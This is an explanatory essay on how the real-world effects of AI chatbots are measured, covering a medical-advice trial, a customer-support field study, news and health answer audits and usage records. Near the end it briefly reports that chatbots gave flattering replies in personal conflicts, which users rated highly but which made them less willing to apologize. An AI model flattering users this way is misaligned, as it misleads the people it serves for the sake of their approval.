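In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the agent, so the groups are alike on average and a clear difference in their results probably comes from the agent. Choosing which result to measure is the hard part. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more, such as death, but have many other causes. A trial with patients like the woman waiting for her biopsy could count how many keep the appointment. Survival matters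 more to them, but it depends so much on the disease and the treatment that a chat's effect would be very hard to detect.

A field experiment follows people in their own jobs or lives, so it is more realistic than a trial with invented tasks, but the groups are often harder to keep comparable. In an audit, experts grade an agent's answers to a fixed list of questions. This reveals the agent's mistakes, but not whether anyone believes them. Usage records show what people really ask, but rarely what happened to them afterwards.

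### A trial of medical advice

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 participants, selected to match the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote the medical scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted.

According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, the study used ten scenarios and four groups of participants. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use anything else, such as an internet search. Participants had to work out what illness the person in each scenario might have and whether to treat it at home, see a doctor, go to an emergency room or call an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided on the right course of action beforehand. The researchers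 also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | about 43% |
| People using other methods | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at identifying conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The models themselves also scored low on choosing an action. Even if participants had given the models every detail and followed the advice exactly, they would have improved by only about 13 percentage points.

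### Where the information was lost

In the chat logs, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of their conversations with participants, 22 to 30 percentage points less often than when they received the full scenario. One participant described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out details of the pain's severity, location and frequency, which would probably have pointed to gallstones, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

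The second loss was at least as large. Participants named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. Even if all of those answers came from the chatbot, participants adopted only about half of its correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues found that replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Researchers give a list full marks if it includes the right illness, but users still have to work out which illness on the list is the right one.

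Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort from light. One added that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room, though the symptoms they had mentioned were enough to justify at least asking how the headache began.

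Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, objects that the models' solo scores are somewhat misleading because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. She is right that an ordinary user could not expect 94.9%. But many benchmarks have the same problem because they also supply complete, well-written questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on multiple-choice questions from medical exams than participants did when using the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using them scored below 20%. The comparison with the control group doesn't depend on the solo scores.

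### Would newer models do better?

OpenAI has retired its model that was tested in the trial. It told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce the first loss, which resembles the drop in tests where users reveal a request in pieces. They would reduce the second loss less, because a user with a more accurate list of possible illnesses still has to choose from it. Greater medical knowledge could improve the advice on urgency, but it could hardly improve the naming of conditions, because the old models already scored 94.9% on that when given full scenarios.

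Doctors deal with missing details by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. The 2026 paper tests newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on whether they ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans. No members of the public took part, so the results don't show what patients do next. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with people and newer models.

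Users' training also makes a difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know better than the public which details to report, and can recognize a good suggestion they would not have thought of themselves.

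### Customer support with an assistant

The best-known workplace study is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). It covers 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. Suppose both groups start at 2.0 resolved issues an hour, and the group with the tool rises to 2.4 while the other rises to 2.1. The first group would probably have reached 2.1 anyway, so the tool's effect is 0.3 issues an hour, or 14%. This comparison would overstate the effect if managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving faster.

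The real gain averaged 15%. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. They suggest that the assistant spreads the practices of the best workers, which would explain why those workers had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that an assistant can disrupt the work of top performers.

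Why did this tool help when the medical chatbots didn't? Expertise alone can't be the reason, since novices gained the most. The working conditions were probably more important:

- The assistant supported workers during live conversations with customers, so they did not have to describe an unfamiliar problem from scratch, as the trial's participants did.
- Support workers handle similar problems every day and can ask the customer for a missing detail. They can also reject a suggestion that looks wrong.
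- The main measure was issues resolved per hour, so doing the same work faster counted as a gain. The medical trial counted only correct answers.

The last difference limits any comparison between the two results. A chatbot might have saved the trial's participants time without improving their decisions. According to the summary of the other study in *Generative AI in Action*, the support assistant saved time with little average change in resolution rates or customer satisfaction.

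### Journalists check the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organized one of the largest audits. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed assistants' answers to news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Including minor problems raises the figure to 81%, according to ASIS International. The most common significant issue was poor sourcing, found in 31% of answers, which includes attributing a false claim to a news organization that never made it.

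Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the rates of significant issues for each assistant:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the 45% headline figure; the other three average about 34%. The 45% is not the share of answers that were false, since an answer could count as a sourcing failure for having no sources.

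Chatbots do better in newer audits, partly because these audits test different things. In February 2026, researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Many scored above 90%, though accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Picking the right option is easier than writing an accurate, well-sourced summary, so these scores don't show that the problems the EBU found have gone away.

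Neither audit shows whether people would be better informed by other means. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) does compare chatbots with search engines. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. In the Oxford trial, though, people who mostly used Google identified illnesses better than people with chatbots. The results are compatible because NPR graded the answers, while the Oxford team graded what people concluded from them.

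### Experts check medical answers

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (April 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers, according to HealthDay (2026). An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm.

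The experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions. ScienceAlert gives overall rates of 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. (BMJ Group describes all of Grok's 58% as highly problematic, but that would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots together, which seems unlikely given that overall quality did not differ significantly between the five.)

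The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may overstate how common bad answers are. An audit by Draelos and colleagues used questions that patients might ask. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarizes the audit's results as 21.6% problematic answers for Claude and 43.2% for Llama, with unsafe answers ranging from 5% to 13%. These rates are lower but still substantial.

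OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Multiplying that number by an audit's error rate would not give a sound estimate of harm, because auditors don't draw their questions at random from what users ask, and many users will ignore bad advice or check it. Hard questions are much more useful for finding out which mistakes an agent can make than for estimating how often it makes them.

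### Five chatbots, ten weeks

In October 2026, news outlets reported poor results from a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers tended to be incomplete, lacking in context or poorly sourced. The study behind these reports appears to be *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* also describes it as an audit of five models.

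Full Fact's team asked the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they graded repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used benchmark answers they had written and five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and fair treatment of democratically important questions.

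Full Fact called the picture "mixed", a milder verdict than the headlines. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods around the sensitive ones. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead someone about their rights. Repeating the questions also revealed inconsistencies. For example, one model did not repeat a coherent answer it had given earlier.

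### What people ask and what benchmarks test

In OpenAI's usage study, people asked ChatGPT for practical guidance more than for anything else. Many common benchmarks instead test code, maths, factual recall or instructions with countable requirements, because programs can mark the answers. HealthBench comes closer to what people ask, but it grades a reply to an existing conversation, so it can't show whether a user would have left out a symptom or misunderstood the advice.

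This mismatch can change which agent looks better. Suppose agent A scores 90 on checkable tasks and 50 on advice, while agent B scores 80 and 70. On a benchmark with 80% checkable tasks and 20% advice, A averages 82 and B averages 78. For a user who wants advice 60% of the time, A averages 66 and B averages 74.

Usage records can help developers choose a better mix of questions, but they provide little information about results. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. The records include users' symptoms, how urgently the tool advised them to seek care, and what they said they would do next. They don't show whether users did what they said or whether the advice was right. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a chat, so any difference between the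 two groups may come from who chose each format. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* finds that surveys and experiments on symptom checking also rely largely on people's intentions.

User satisfaction is good evidence about things users can judge for themselves, such as whether a chatbot's recipes taste good. It is also good evidence about benefits that an accuracy audit doesn't measure, such as saving time or explaining a confusing letter from a hospital. It is weak evidence about diagnoses, since the Oxford participants could not reliably pick out the good suggestions. It is also weak evidence about personal conflicts, where people gave higher ratings to flattering replies that made them less willing to apologize. Satisfaction can also miss a benefit. Support workers resolved 15% more issues an hour with their assistant, but their customers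 were on average about as satisfied as before.
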